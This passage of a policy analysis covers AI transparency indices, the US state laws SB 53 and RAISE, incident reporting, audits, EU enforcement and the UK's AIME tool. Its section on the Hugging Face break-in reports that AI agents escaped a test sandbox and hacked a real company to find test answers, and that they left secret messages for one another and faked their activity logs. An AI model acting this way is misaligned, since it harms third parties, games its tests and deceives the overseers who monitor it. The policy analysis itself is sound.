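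The burden would fall hardest on small firms, for which Bogen and colleagues suggest a separate, lighter version of the framework. Layers also help only with differences in readers' expertise. A Hiroshima report would still be about an organisation, so a researcher studying one model would still need its system card.

### An outside measure of disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids some of these problems by scoring every company on the same precise questions. The most recent edition, from December 2025, has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what went into a company's main model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 concern its use and effects. One indicator is whether the company evaluates a model's risks before release and publishes the results when it releases the model.

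*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes how the researchers produced the scores:

1. They contacted 23 companies and asked each to report on all 100 indicators. Seven agreed.
2. They gathered public information themselves on six others: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. An AI agent searched in parallel and found some disclosures that the humans had missed.
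3. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion.
4. Each company saw its scores and could correct them or disclose more. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points at this stage.

| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
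| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |
| All 13 | 41 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. On average, companies earned 27% of the points for what went into the model, 46% for the model itself and 49% for its use and effects. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose far more than is usual among its competitors. However, IBM's model was much smaller and cheaper than those of the frontier developers, so IBM may have had fewer secrets to protect.

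The fall from an average of 58 in 2024 exaggerates how much companies changed, because the researchers made the test harder. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. Anthropic and Mistral also stopped preparing their own reports, so they missed a chance to reveal new information. But some of the decline is real. AI21, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

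The results on risk resemble those from the first Hiroshima round. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Eight listed the safeguards they had added during training, but only three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Companies seem much more willing to name a practice than to show its results, whether the questionnaire is loose or strict.

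Whether a company has filed a Hiroshima report is a poor guide to how much it discloses about its models. IBM was not among the first 19 organisations to file. Microsoft was among them but declined to take part in the index.

The OECD found that companies selling to other businesses often disclose information privately, whereas Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) finds that such companies publish considerably more than the rest. These findings seem to conflict, most likely because the two studies looked at different companies. The index scored only four developers that sell mainly to businesses, and all four had agreed to submit reports. One company that refused argued that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a business focused on enterprise customers. Private disclosure may therefore be common among companies that the index didn't score.

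The index is already dated. It scored the companies' main models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, and came out just before California's disclosure rules took effect, so it can't show whether those rules led companies to publish more. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is more recent but covers only how 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models. It finds uneven progress and warns that both voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly favour private disclosure.

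### Whether to rank the reports

At the June 2025 meeting in Tokyo, Ema and colleagues presented criteria for judging Hiroshima reports and a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly. They and the OECD give several reasons:

- a ranking could punish a company for honestly describing a weakness;
- companies that expected a low place might not take part;
- companies might write whatever earned points, which would make the scores less informative;
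- a single scale would ignore differences between industries and cultures.

The objectors were mostly companies that would have been ranked, so they had an interest in the outcome. Readers choosing a supplier will compare companies anyway. As Bogen and colleagues point out, a company with strong practices also gains little reputation from reporting if nobody can see that it is better than its competitors.

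Whether honesty hurts a company's rank depends on what the ranking measures. Suppose one company writes that it has no outside testers and explains why, while another writes two vague pages about its commitment to safety. A ranking of safety practices might put the honest company last, since the vague one has admitted nothing, but a ranking of disclosure would put the honest company first. A disclosure ranking is also much easier to produce, because it requires judging only whether a company answered the question.

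The index ranks companies on disclosure, and its history offers some evidence on the other objections. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, which is consistent with the fear that rankings put companies off. But some companies said they refused because they were too busy or were not AI developers, and the 2025 questions were more demanding. The researchers scored some companies that did not submit reports, so refusing did not always keep a company out of the ranking.

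Rankings can also get companies to reveal more. During the 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. By the 2025 edition, eight of the 13 companies had disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft. Most companies in the White House study had published nothing on that subject. The two groups of companies differ, but the researchers credit the index with prompting some of the new disclosures.

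A stronger objection is that companies may write their reports to earn points. If a ranking gave a point for mentioning outside testers, companies would soon mention them, however little testing those testers did. The index reduces this problem by requiring specific facts and raising its standards when an answer turns out to be useless. In 2025, for example, it stopped giving points for descriptions as general as "text generation" and required companies to say which abilities they had specifically trained for.

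A ranking of the Hiroshima reports would be less reliable than the index because the organisations are so different. Readers would learn nothing about a school or a frontier developer from seeing both on one scale. Scoring only the model developers, on a short list of questions they can all answer, would make more sense. Bogen and colleagues suggest the milder option of letting readers filter the reports by size, role and topic. A bank could then compare three suppliers' answers and judge them for itself.

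## How reports are checked: incident reports, audits and penalties

The OECD barely checks Hiroshima reports, so a customer comparing suppliers has to trust what each one says. California can fine large developers that mislead the public or break their own frameworks. New York will be able to do the same from January 2027, and Illinois will add a yearly audit requirement in 2028. The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers because it can test models itself and order changes.

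### Removal from the OECD's list

Under the rules for the pilot of version 2.0, the OECD can delist an organisation that knowingly gave false information or acted differently from what it reported. The rules describe no way of investigating an organisation, so the evidence would have to come from a court, a journalist or someone inside the company.

OpenAI, for example, has filed a Hiroshima report, and California is suing it over allegedly misleading statements about how it monitors and contains its models. If the report made the same statements and a court found them false, the OECD would have grounds to delist OpenAI. This would remove the company from a web page but have little other effect. Delisting probably matters more to a small firm that advertises its participation to customers, but few people are likely to investigate a small firm's report.

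### Fines in California and New York

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets out the penalties under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law bans;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
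- doesn't comply with its own framework.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while amending the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

Alder, the hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, earns $1 million, the maximum fine, about every 26 minutes. Multiple fines would cost it more, but the section has no rule for counting violations. If Alder ran a model for 60 days without a safeguard that its framework promised, a court might find one violation or 60. Even 60 maximum fines would total only 0.3% of Alder's annual revenue.

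Smaller frontier developers have duties under the law but cannot be fined under it for violations, because the penalty section applies only to large frontier developers. The attorney general would have to use some other law against a company like Birch, which has $80 million in revenue.

New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. After a hearing, the state's new oversight office can also charge a company $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or to correct a false one. Members of the public can't sue under the Act.

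Officials also need to find out when a company has broken the law. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law protects employees who report dangers, but legislators removed contractors from that protection. This was a mistake, because a contractor who tests a model before release may be among the first to notice that the company has broken a promise.

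### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework requires for that category. These safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

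OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, based on its tests and its internal experts' judgment. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

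Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

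OpenAI's position would be stronger if it had clarified the framework before it needed the narrower reading. Good faith might not protect it, because the California Legislature wrote a good-faith exception into the ban on misleading statements but not into the duty to follow a framework. If a court preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have broken the law while honestly believing it had complied, though its good faith might reduce the fine.

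The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California's later suit against OpenAI arose from different events.

### Whether fines reward vague promises

The dispute supports the objection that fining companies for broken promises gives them a reason to make vaguer ones. Critics could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework because it had tied particular safeguards to a particular risk category. That accusation would have been much harder to make if OpenAI had promised only "appropriate" safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, says the law's minimum requirements are already low.

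Defenders of the law reply that its main purpose is to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that governments should let companies design their own safeguards and then verify their claims, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules now and companies hold much of the necessary expertise. Brookings similarly argues for starting with structured transparency and using what it reveals to write later rules. The Carnegie report's contributors include people who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well but aren't all detached from it.

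This is a good argument for leaving the choice of safeguards to companies, but it doesn't answer the objection. A framework full of phrases like "where appropriate" produces hardly any evidence and gives officials nothing to verify.

Companies weaken their promises even when no one can fine them. The Seoul commitments had no legal penalties, yet several signatories never published a framework and others loosened theirs. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient. They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for large training runs won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. If they are right, abolishing the fines wouldn't make companies' promises precise again.

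Publicity also discourages vagueness to some extent. ARI, otherwise critical of the law, credits it with letting independent experts criticise what companies do. A company whose framework contains almost no detail looks bad next to a competitor that gives numbers, if customers or journalists compare the two.

The most practical answer to this objection is to keep the fines and require a minimum level of detail. New York already requires frameworks to describe practices "in detail", and *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail as one of the choices California faces in implementing its law. California could, for example, require every framework to specify who tests a model, for how long, and which results would stop a release. Companies would still choose the numbers, but they would have to state them.

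### What developers must report after an incident

The three states also require every frontier developer, large or small, to report critical safety incidents to the authorities. They define four kinds:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
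4. a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

The first three categories apply only if someone has been harmed. If thieves copied Alder's most dangerous model but nobody had been hurt yet, Alder wouldn't have to report the theft under these laws. According to the State Assembly's analysis, amendments to California's bill narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause harm.

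| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having enough facts to reasonably believe, that it happened | 72 hours after having enough facts to reasonably believe that it happened |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |

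The 24-hour warning goes to an authority that can deal with the danger, such as the police. In New York the developer must still send the usual report within 72 hours. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois are better for stopping a continuing attack, though a company may know little after three days. New York lets the company amend its report later.

The reports are confidential. California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security, according to the copy of the statute at CounselStack. The office's first yearly report to the legislature on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first report, which will contain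 anonymised and combined information, is due a year later. A business that uses a model may therefore never learn that the model was involved in an incident.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off. Its agents escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who had carried it out. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible for the breach.

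*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the states' definition to these events. No one was physically injured and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category, which has three parts, could fit.

| Requirement | For reporting | Against reporting |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information | They may simply have used every available means to finish the task |
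| This didn't happen in a test designed to elicit it | OpenAI was testing hacking in a closed environment, not deception or attacks on real companies | It did happen during a test, with safeguards switched off |
| It showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | The models attacked a real company without instructions to do so | The harm was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |

Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reached the same conclusion for a simpler reason, reporting that the law expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation. The exclusion is narrower than KQED reported, covering only tests designed to produce the deceptive behaviour itself.

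California agreed that OpenAI didn't have to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had written in July that nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Later in August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation showing that the agents had left one another secret messages. It also showed that they had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is a fairly clear case of deceiving whoever monitors those logs.

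The answer therefore depends mainly on whether the break-in involved a catastrophic risk. A lawyer for OpenAI could say that it did little damage and was far from a disaster. A lawyer for the state could reply that hundreds of agents had carried out a cyberattack that no human ordered, and that the law names autonomous cyberattacks as one of the dangers. OpenAI probably didn't have to report the break-in, but this is less certain than Snow's answer suggests.

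Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer has to decide whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous before it knows whether to report, yet officials often need the report to find this out. They would extend the reporting duty to unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities and security failures, even when no one is hurt. Existing laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, so the wider duty would add little work for companies. Arnold and Llerena would also let officials demand more detail after a serious event.

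A reporting deadline also has no effect until the company notices the problem. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had good reason to defend the bill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

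### The laws California used against OpenAI

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither of them SB 53:

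- the unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices;
- the public nuisance statute, which covers conduct that endangers a community or a large number of people.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The alleged conduct resembles violations of SB 53, and violating that law could count as an unlawful practice under the unfair competition law.

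The older laws give the state clear advantages over SB 53. SB 53 provides only for fines, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Neither of the older laws requires the state to show that the break-in was a critical safety incident.

According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 would have required it to report only the cases that fit one of the four categories. The complaint also says that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, even a formal investigation has got the state far less than it wanted.

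OpenAI told Boone that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, which supports OpenAI's point about other laboratories. But the court will still have to decide whether OpenAI misled the public, which it could have done even if its competitors share the problem.

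### What an Illinois audit can establish

From 2028, large frontier developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Cooley lists the auditor's tasks:

- judging whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act;
- assessing its internal controls and governance;
- identifying material departures from the Act's requirements;
- recommending improvements where appropriate.

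Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted version of the report. It must also give the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

The Act requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so an auditor can check whether they did, even though the Act sets no safety standard. The table applies this check to statements like those in Alder's framework and transparency report.

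| Alder's statement | What an auditor can establish | What remains a matter of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| An outside laboratory will test safeguards for 30 days before release | Whether the laboratory did so, from contracts and test logs | Whether 30 days is long enough |
| A lead of 20 points over the search-engine group counts as dangerous | Whether Alder ran the test properly and added safeguards after a lead of 26 | Whether 20 points is a sensible threshold |
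| Outsiders "rarely" got past the safeguards | That they succeeded four times in 500 attempts | Whether 0.8% is low enough for release |
| Alder will consider external input "where appropriate" | Whether anyone recorded considering it | Whether Alder should have acted on it |

A company could therefore pass its audit with a dangerous model if it set itself an easy standard and met it. Cooley says AI audits involve verifying "the actual effectiveness of risk mitigation measures", which sounds more demanding. An auditor could report the 0.8%, but the Act sets no pass mark to compare it with.

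Even so, an auditor could answer many of the questions that outsiders can't. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have checked which tests OpenAI ran, what its experts concluded and whether they reached that conclusion before the release. The auditor would still have had to interpret the framework's ambiguous sentence, and a court might have to settle a disagreement about its meaning.

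The value of an outside review also depends on who sets its scope. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let them examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, though it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. An Illinois auditor will have a legal right to the materials it reasonably needs to check compliance, so a company shouldn't be able to exclude an inconvenient period from the audit.

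The developer will still choose and pay the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be rehired may be lenient. The Act bans specified conflicts of interest and requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards. These standards are well established for company accounts but hardly exist for frontier model safety, so the first auditors will have to work out much of the method themselves.

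Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by revealing weaknesses and policies that companies haven't followed. Helping regulators find these problems is one of the best reasons for the public to want audit reports.

### What the EU's AI Office can do

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, which no state law does. The AI Office can therefore object that a company's safeguards are too weak, even if the company has fully followed its own framework.

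Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, mainly through the AI Office, has been able to:

- demand documents and information from the developer;
- evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to its source code;
- require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

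Alder's maximum fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Birch, which California can't fine under SB 53, could face a fine of up to €15 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it false or incomplete information, or for refusing it access to a model.

The EU code's rules on incidents are broader than those of the US states. A signatory must send an initial report within two days if its model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is injured, so these rules apply much more clearly to the Hugging Face attack than SB 53 does. However, one of the models involved was unreleased, and it is less clear how far the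 code's duties extend to models not yet on the European market.

In early December 2026 these powers were only four months old, a short time to investigate a complex model, hear the developer's defence and decide on a fine. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

Information that the AI Office collects might eventually help American officials too. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. But those agreements are with countries, so California couldn't count on the Commission for information that OpenAI had refused to give the state.

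## How a self-assessment tool works: the UK's AI Management Essentials and others

DSIT designed AI Management Essentials (AIME) for firms like Dogwood, the hypothetical 30-person company that builds on Alder's model. In February 2026, a year after a consultation closed, the department decided not to publish the finished tool. The draft questionnaire is still on the government's website, and it shows in detail how self-assessment works and where it can go wrong.

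### What AIME asks

DSIT's *AI Management Essentials* (2024), the consultation document, names the three frameworks behind the questions:

- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems;
- the Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency;
- the EU's AI Act.

DSIT tried a prototype in three pilots with companies, then showed it to regulators, government departments and small firms at three workshops. Completing AIME would not have shown that a firm complied with any of the three frameworks.

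The draft has 54 multiple-choice questions in ten sections, grouped under three themes.

| Theme | Sections | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | AI system record; AI policy; fairness | 15 |
| Managing risks | Impact assessment; risk assessment; data management; bias mitigation; data protection | 29 |
| Communication | Issue reporting; third-party communication | 10 |

Each section opens with a statement of good practice, such as "We have a clear, accessible and suitable AI policy for our organisation." The questions that follow help the firm see how far the statement is true. Most answers are yes or no, or a choice between "Yes, for all", "Yes, for some" and "Not for any".

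AIME covered a firm's processes, not its products. It offered no certificate and did not require firms to publish their answers. DSIT consulted only on the questions and never published the ratings and recommended actions that were to follow from the answers.

DSIT suggested that someone with broad knowledge of the organisation, such as the chief technology officer, should fill in the form, perhaps with help from an AI ethics officer. A 30-person firm is unlikely to have an AI ethics officer, so whoever judges its processes would often be the person who set them up.

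### Dogwood fills in the form

Suppose Dogwood sells software that uses Alder's model to rank job applicants. Its staff also use three AI tools from other companies: a coding assistant, a website chatbot and a service that transcribes meetings. Dogwood lists its AI systems in a spreadsheet, but nobody has added the transcription service, which a salesperson signed up for. The table shows Dogwood's answers to some of the questions in DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool (accessible)*.

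| Question, shortened | Dogwood's answer | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Do you keep a record of your AI systems? | Yes | 1.2 |
| 1.2 What proportion of your systems are in it? | The majority | 1.3 |
| 1.3 Do you have a process for adding new systems? | No | 1.4 |
| 1.4 Do you request and receive documents from suppliers for the record? | Sometimes | 1.5 |
| 1.5 How often do you review the record? | Once a year | Next section |
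| 3.1 Do your AI systems directly affect individuals? | Yes | 3.2 |
| 3.2 Do you have clear definitions of fairness for them? | Not for any | Skips the other three fairness questions |
| 6.1 Do you train, fine-tune or otherwise develop AI systems using data? | No | Skips four questions about that data |
| 7.2 Do you have full records of the data used to train bought-in systems? | Not for any | Skips the question about checking that data for bias |
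| 7.4 Do you have processes for complying with rules on bias? | Yes | Next section |

If Dogwood had no spreadsheet, it would skip the other four questions about the record. The branches therefore save the most time for firms with the least in place. A firm that answers "no" wherever it can answers only 26 of the 54 questions, but it misses the chance to learn from the questions it skips, unless the recommended actions cover the same points.

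The fairness branch is harsher. Every three months, Dogwood compares how many men and women its software shortlists, but because it hasn't written down what it means by fairness, it never reaches question 3.3, which asks about ways of detecting unfair outcomes. The form therefore treats Dogwood like a firm that doesn't check at all. Dogwood is still ahead of such a firm, although DSIT could fairly reply that the comparison is of limited use until Dogwood has decided what result would be unacceptable.

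The bias branch has a clearer fault. Dogwood has no record of the training data because Alder hasn't supplied one, so the form has it skip question 7.3, on due diligence. Dogwood therefore misses the advice it most needs, a note under that question that suggests asking the supplier for the results of its bias audits. It could do this without seeing any of the data.

Question 6.1 is difficult because it's unclear whether Dogwood has "otherwise" developed a system using data. Dogwood hasn't trained or fine-tuned a model, but its standing instructions to Alder's model include 200 old applications, marked to show whom employers hired. Dogwood decides that this doesn't count, so it skips a question about whether its data are representative. The model could still copy any prejudice in the employers' past decisions.

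### What a rating would have told Dogwood

Suppose DSIT had given two points for the best answer to a question, one for a middling answer and none for the worst. Dogwood would score five out of ten for its record of AI systems and zero for fairness. Its recommended actions might read:

> Make one person responsible for adding new AI tools to your record. Write down what a fair shortlist means for your product, and check your results against it.

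This would be useful to a firm that didn't know where to begin. Dogwood would learn that fairness was its weakest area, and someone might notice that the transcription service was missing when they tried to answer question 1.2 honestly.

The data management rating would be much less informative. After question 6.1, Dogwood answers only one more question in that section, on whether it has written contracts with companies that process personal data for it. It does, which earns two points. If DSIT ignored the four skipped questions, Dogwood would get two out of two on the basis of its contracts. If DSIT counted them as zeros, Dogwood would get two out of ten and look careless about training data, even though it trains no models. DSIT would have needed to separate questions that a firm skips because they don't apply from those it skips because it has a weakness.

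Even a well-designed rating wouldn't show whether Dogwood's software treats applicants fairly. Suppose the software shortlists 30% of men and 18% of women with similar qualifications. Dogwood found the gap through its own comparison and its engineers are working on it, but the company scores zero on the fairness section. A competitor's software has the same gap, but the competitor could choose the top answer to every fairness question because it defines fairness as never showing the model an applicant's sex, regularly checks that this information is removed, and reviews the process twice a year.

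A firm can do well on AIME, as it can under the US state laws, by meeting an easy standard it set for itself. The consequences are milder with AIME because nobody else sees the rating, but the competitor's managers might wrongly conclude that they have nothing to fix.

AIME also has no question about human oversight, such as whether a person reviews rejected applications before the employer turns people away. CIPL (2025), a data policy think tank, pointed out this gap in its response to the consultation. It also complained that AIME had no questions on accountability, which isn't quite right, because question 2.4 covers whether the firm's AI policy sets out clear roles and responsibilities. The lack of a question on oversight is more serious because the EU's AI Act, one of AIME's three sources, classes hiring software as high-risk and requires human oversight of it.

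### What the consultation found

The consultation ran from 6 November 2024 to 29 January 2025 and drew 65 responses. According to DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool*, they came from businesses of all sizes, trade associations, professional bodies, academics and legal services. The government's response says that the "vast majority" thought the tool valuable, but gives no percentages and doesn't say how many respondents were small firms. The missing breakdown matters because trade bodies and large companies may like a tool that a ten-person company would not finish.

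The accountants' body ICAEW, for example, agreed in its *AI Management Essentials (AIME) Consultation* (2025) that small firms struggle to find their way around AI frameworks. Respondents also liked DSIT's plan to turn the form into an interactive decision tree that shows one question at a time. Their complaints, as DSIT summarises them, were mostly about detail:

- the technical language was too hard for people without AI expertise;
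- some questions were subjective, or implied more governance than a small firm needs;
- users of bought-in AI often couldn't see their suppliers' data and processes;
- asking how often a firm reviews its policy says little about how good the review is;
- the form should say more about monitoring AI after launch and training staff.

Question 9.5 shows the problem with subjective wording. It asks whether the firm responds to concerns "in a timely manner", and a note suggests 72 hours as a rule of thumb. A firm that usually takes two weeks could still call that timely for a business of its size.

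Respondents disagreed on whether AIME was too much work. Some found it straightforward, while others doubted that start-ups had the time, money or staff to put the recommended practices in place. Respondents also asked DSIT to add questions on ethics, skills and existing laws. Because one form couldn't become both shorter and more complete, many suggested separate paths based on a firm's size and whether it builds AI or only uses it. On a path for firms that build on other companies' models, Dogwood could have gone straight to the questions it should ask Alder.

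DSIT had also suggested that companies selling AI to the government might have to complete AIME and show that they met a basic standard. Respondents overwhelmingly agreed that this would encourage good practice. Most also accepted that it could disadvantage small suppliers, and some proposed lighter requirements for small firms or low-value contracts.

Respondents also pointed out that the government would need a way to audit the answers. If a £500,000 contract depended on the rating, Dogwood would have a strong reason to tick "All" and leave out the transcription service.

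### Why the government dropped it

DSIT published its response on 6 February 2026. It accepted that AIME was too broad and had "struggled to meet the diverse needs of different users". DSIT said it would not publish the tool or require government suppliers to use it. Instead, it planned to produce simpler guidance for small and medium-sized firms that deploy AI, and to consider adding examples, templates and online tools.

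This is an odd reading of the feedback, because most respondents wanted DSIT to improve the tool, and the separate paths they suggested would have dealt with its main fault. The government also rejected requests to link its guidance to particular laws and standards because these change often. That would save officials from constantly updating the guidance, but it leaves small firms with much of the problem AIME was supposed to solve, which was how the frameworks fit together.

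There is still a good case for the narrower plan. A firm that only uses a chatbot doesn't need questions about how it prepared training data, and such firms far outnumber AI developers. They would gain more from reading short guidance than from starting a thorough questionnaire and abandoning it.

Dogwood might lose out, however. It is a deployer when its staff use the coding assistant, but an application developer when it sells hiring software. Guidance for deployers would help it most with the coding assistant, which carries less risk. DSIT said it would direct firms at other stages to other resources, including BridgeAI, a government-funded programme to help industries adopt AI.

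BridgeAI has since published *AI Governance for Business* (March 2026), which would help with the first section of AIME. It contains a framework for describing each use of AI in the same format, with guidance on finding and reducing the risks. BridgeAI's earlier case studies covered farming, construction, transport and the creative industries, so a hiring-software firm would have to adapt them.

### What the UK has offered since

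No successor to AIME seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (June 2026) announced schemes worth over £200 million to help businesses adopt AI. They include a consortium to write guidance on AI assurance (checking whether AI systems can be trusted), but the document doesn't mention a governance questionnaire for small firms.

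A package announced on 1 December consists mainly of discounts and training from 17 technology and finance companies. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026), the government is also offering small firms its Cyber Action Toolkit, which gives them personalised steps for protecting themselves online. These steps are similar to what AIME's recommended actions might have been, but they cover cyber security.

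Manchester Metropolitan University has gone further than DSIT planned to. Its *New charter helps SMEs to adopt AI responsibly* (2026) describes a free two-day programme that teaches small firms to manage the legal, ethical and operational risks of AI. Firms can then earn a charter mark to show to customers, and those that hold it will undergo annual audits. Dogwood's customers would have more reason to trust this mark than an AIME rating that Dogwood gave itself. Businesses can also train as auditors, which would help the scheme to grow, but the university will have to make sure that firms don't judge one another too leniently.

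### Tools in use elsewhere

Singapore, Australia and Japan all have voluntary tools that a firm can use now. They differ most in how much evidence they expect.

| Tool | Intended users | What the user ends up with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (UK, draft only) | Any organisation, but mainly small firms | A rating and recommended actions, had DSIT finished it | None beyond the answers |
| AI Verify (Singapore) | Developers and owners of an AI system; compliance teams | A summary report that they can show to others | Documents or measurements for each process, with technical tests for some systems |
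| Guidance for AI adoption (Australia) | Any organisation, with a simpler version for beginners | A list of actions, plus templates for a policy and an AI register | The firm should document everything it does and ask suppliers for proof of testing |
| AI Guidelines for Business (Japan) | Developers, providers and business users, each with a separate part | A checklist that the business adapts to its own circumstances | Left largely to the business |

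AI Verify is the most demanding of these tools. Singapore released it in 2022 and later extended it to generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* covers 11 principles. For each, it sets out the outcome a firm should aim for, the processes for achieving it, and the evidence that the firm has followed those processes. The firm states whether it has completed each check and can add an explanation.

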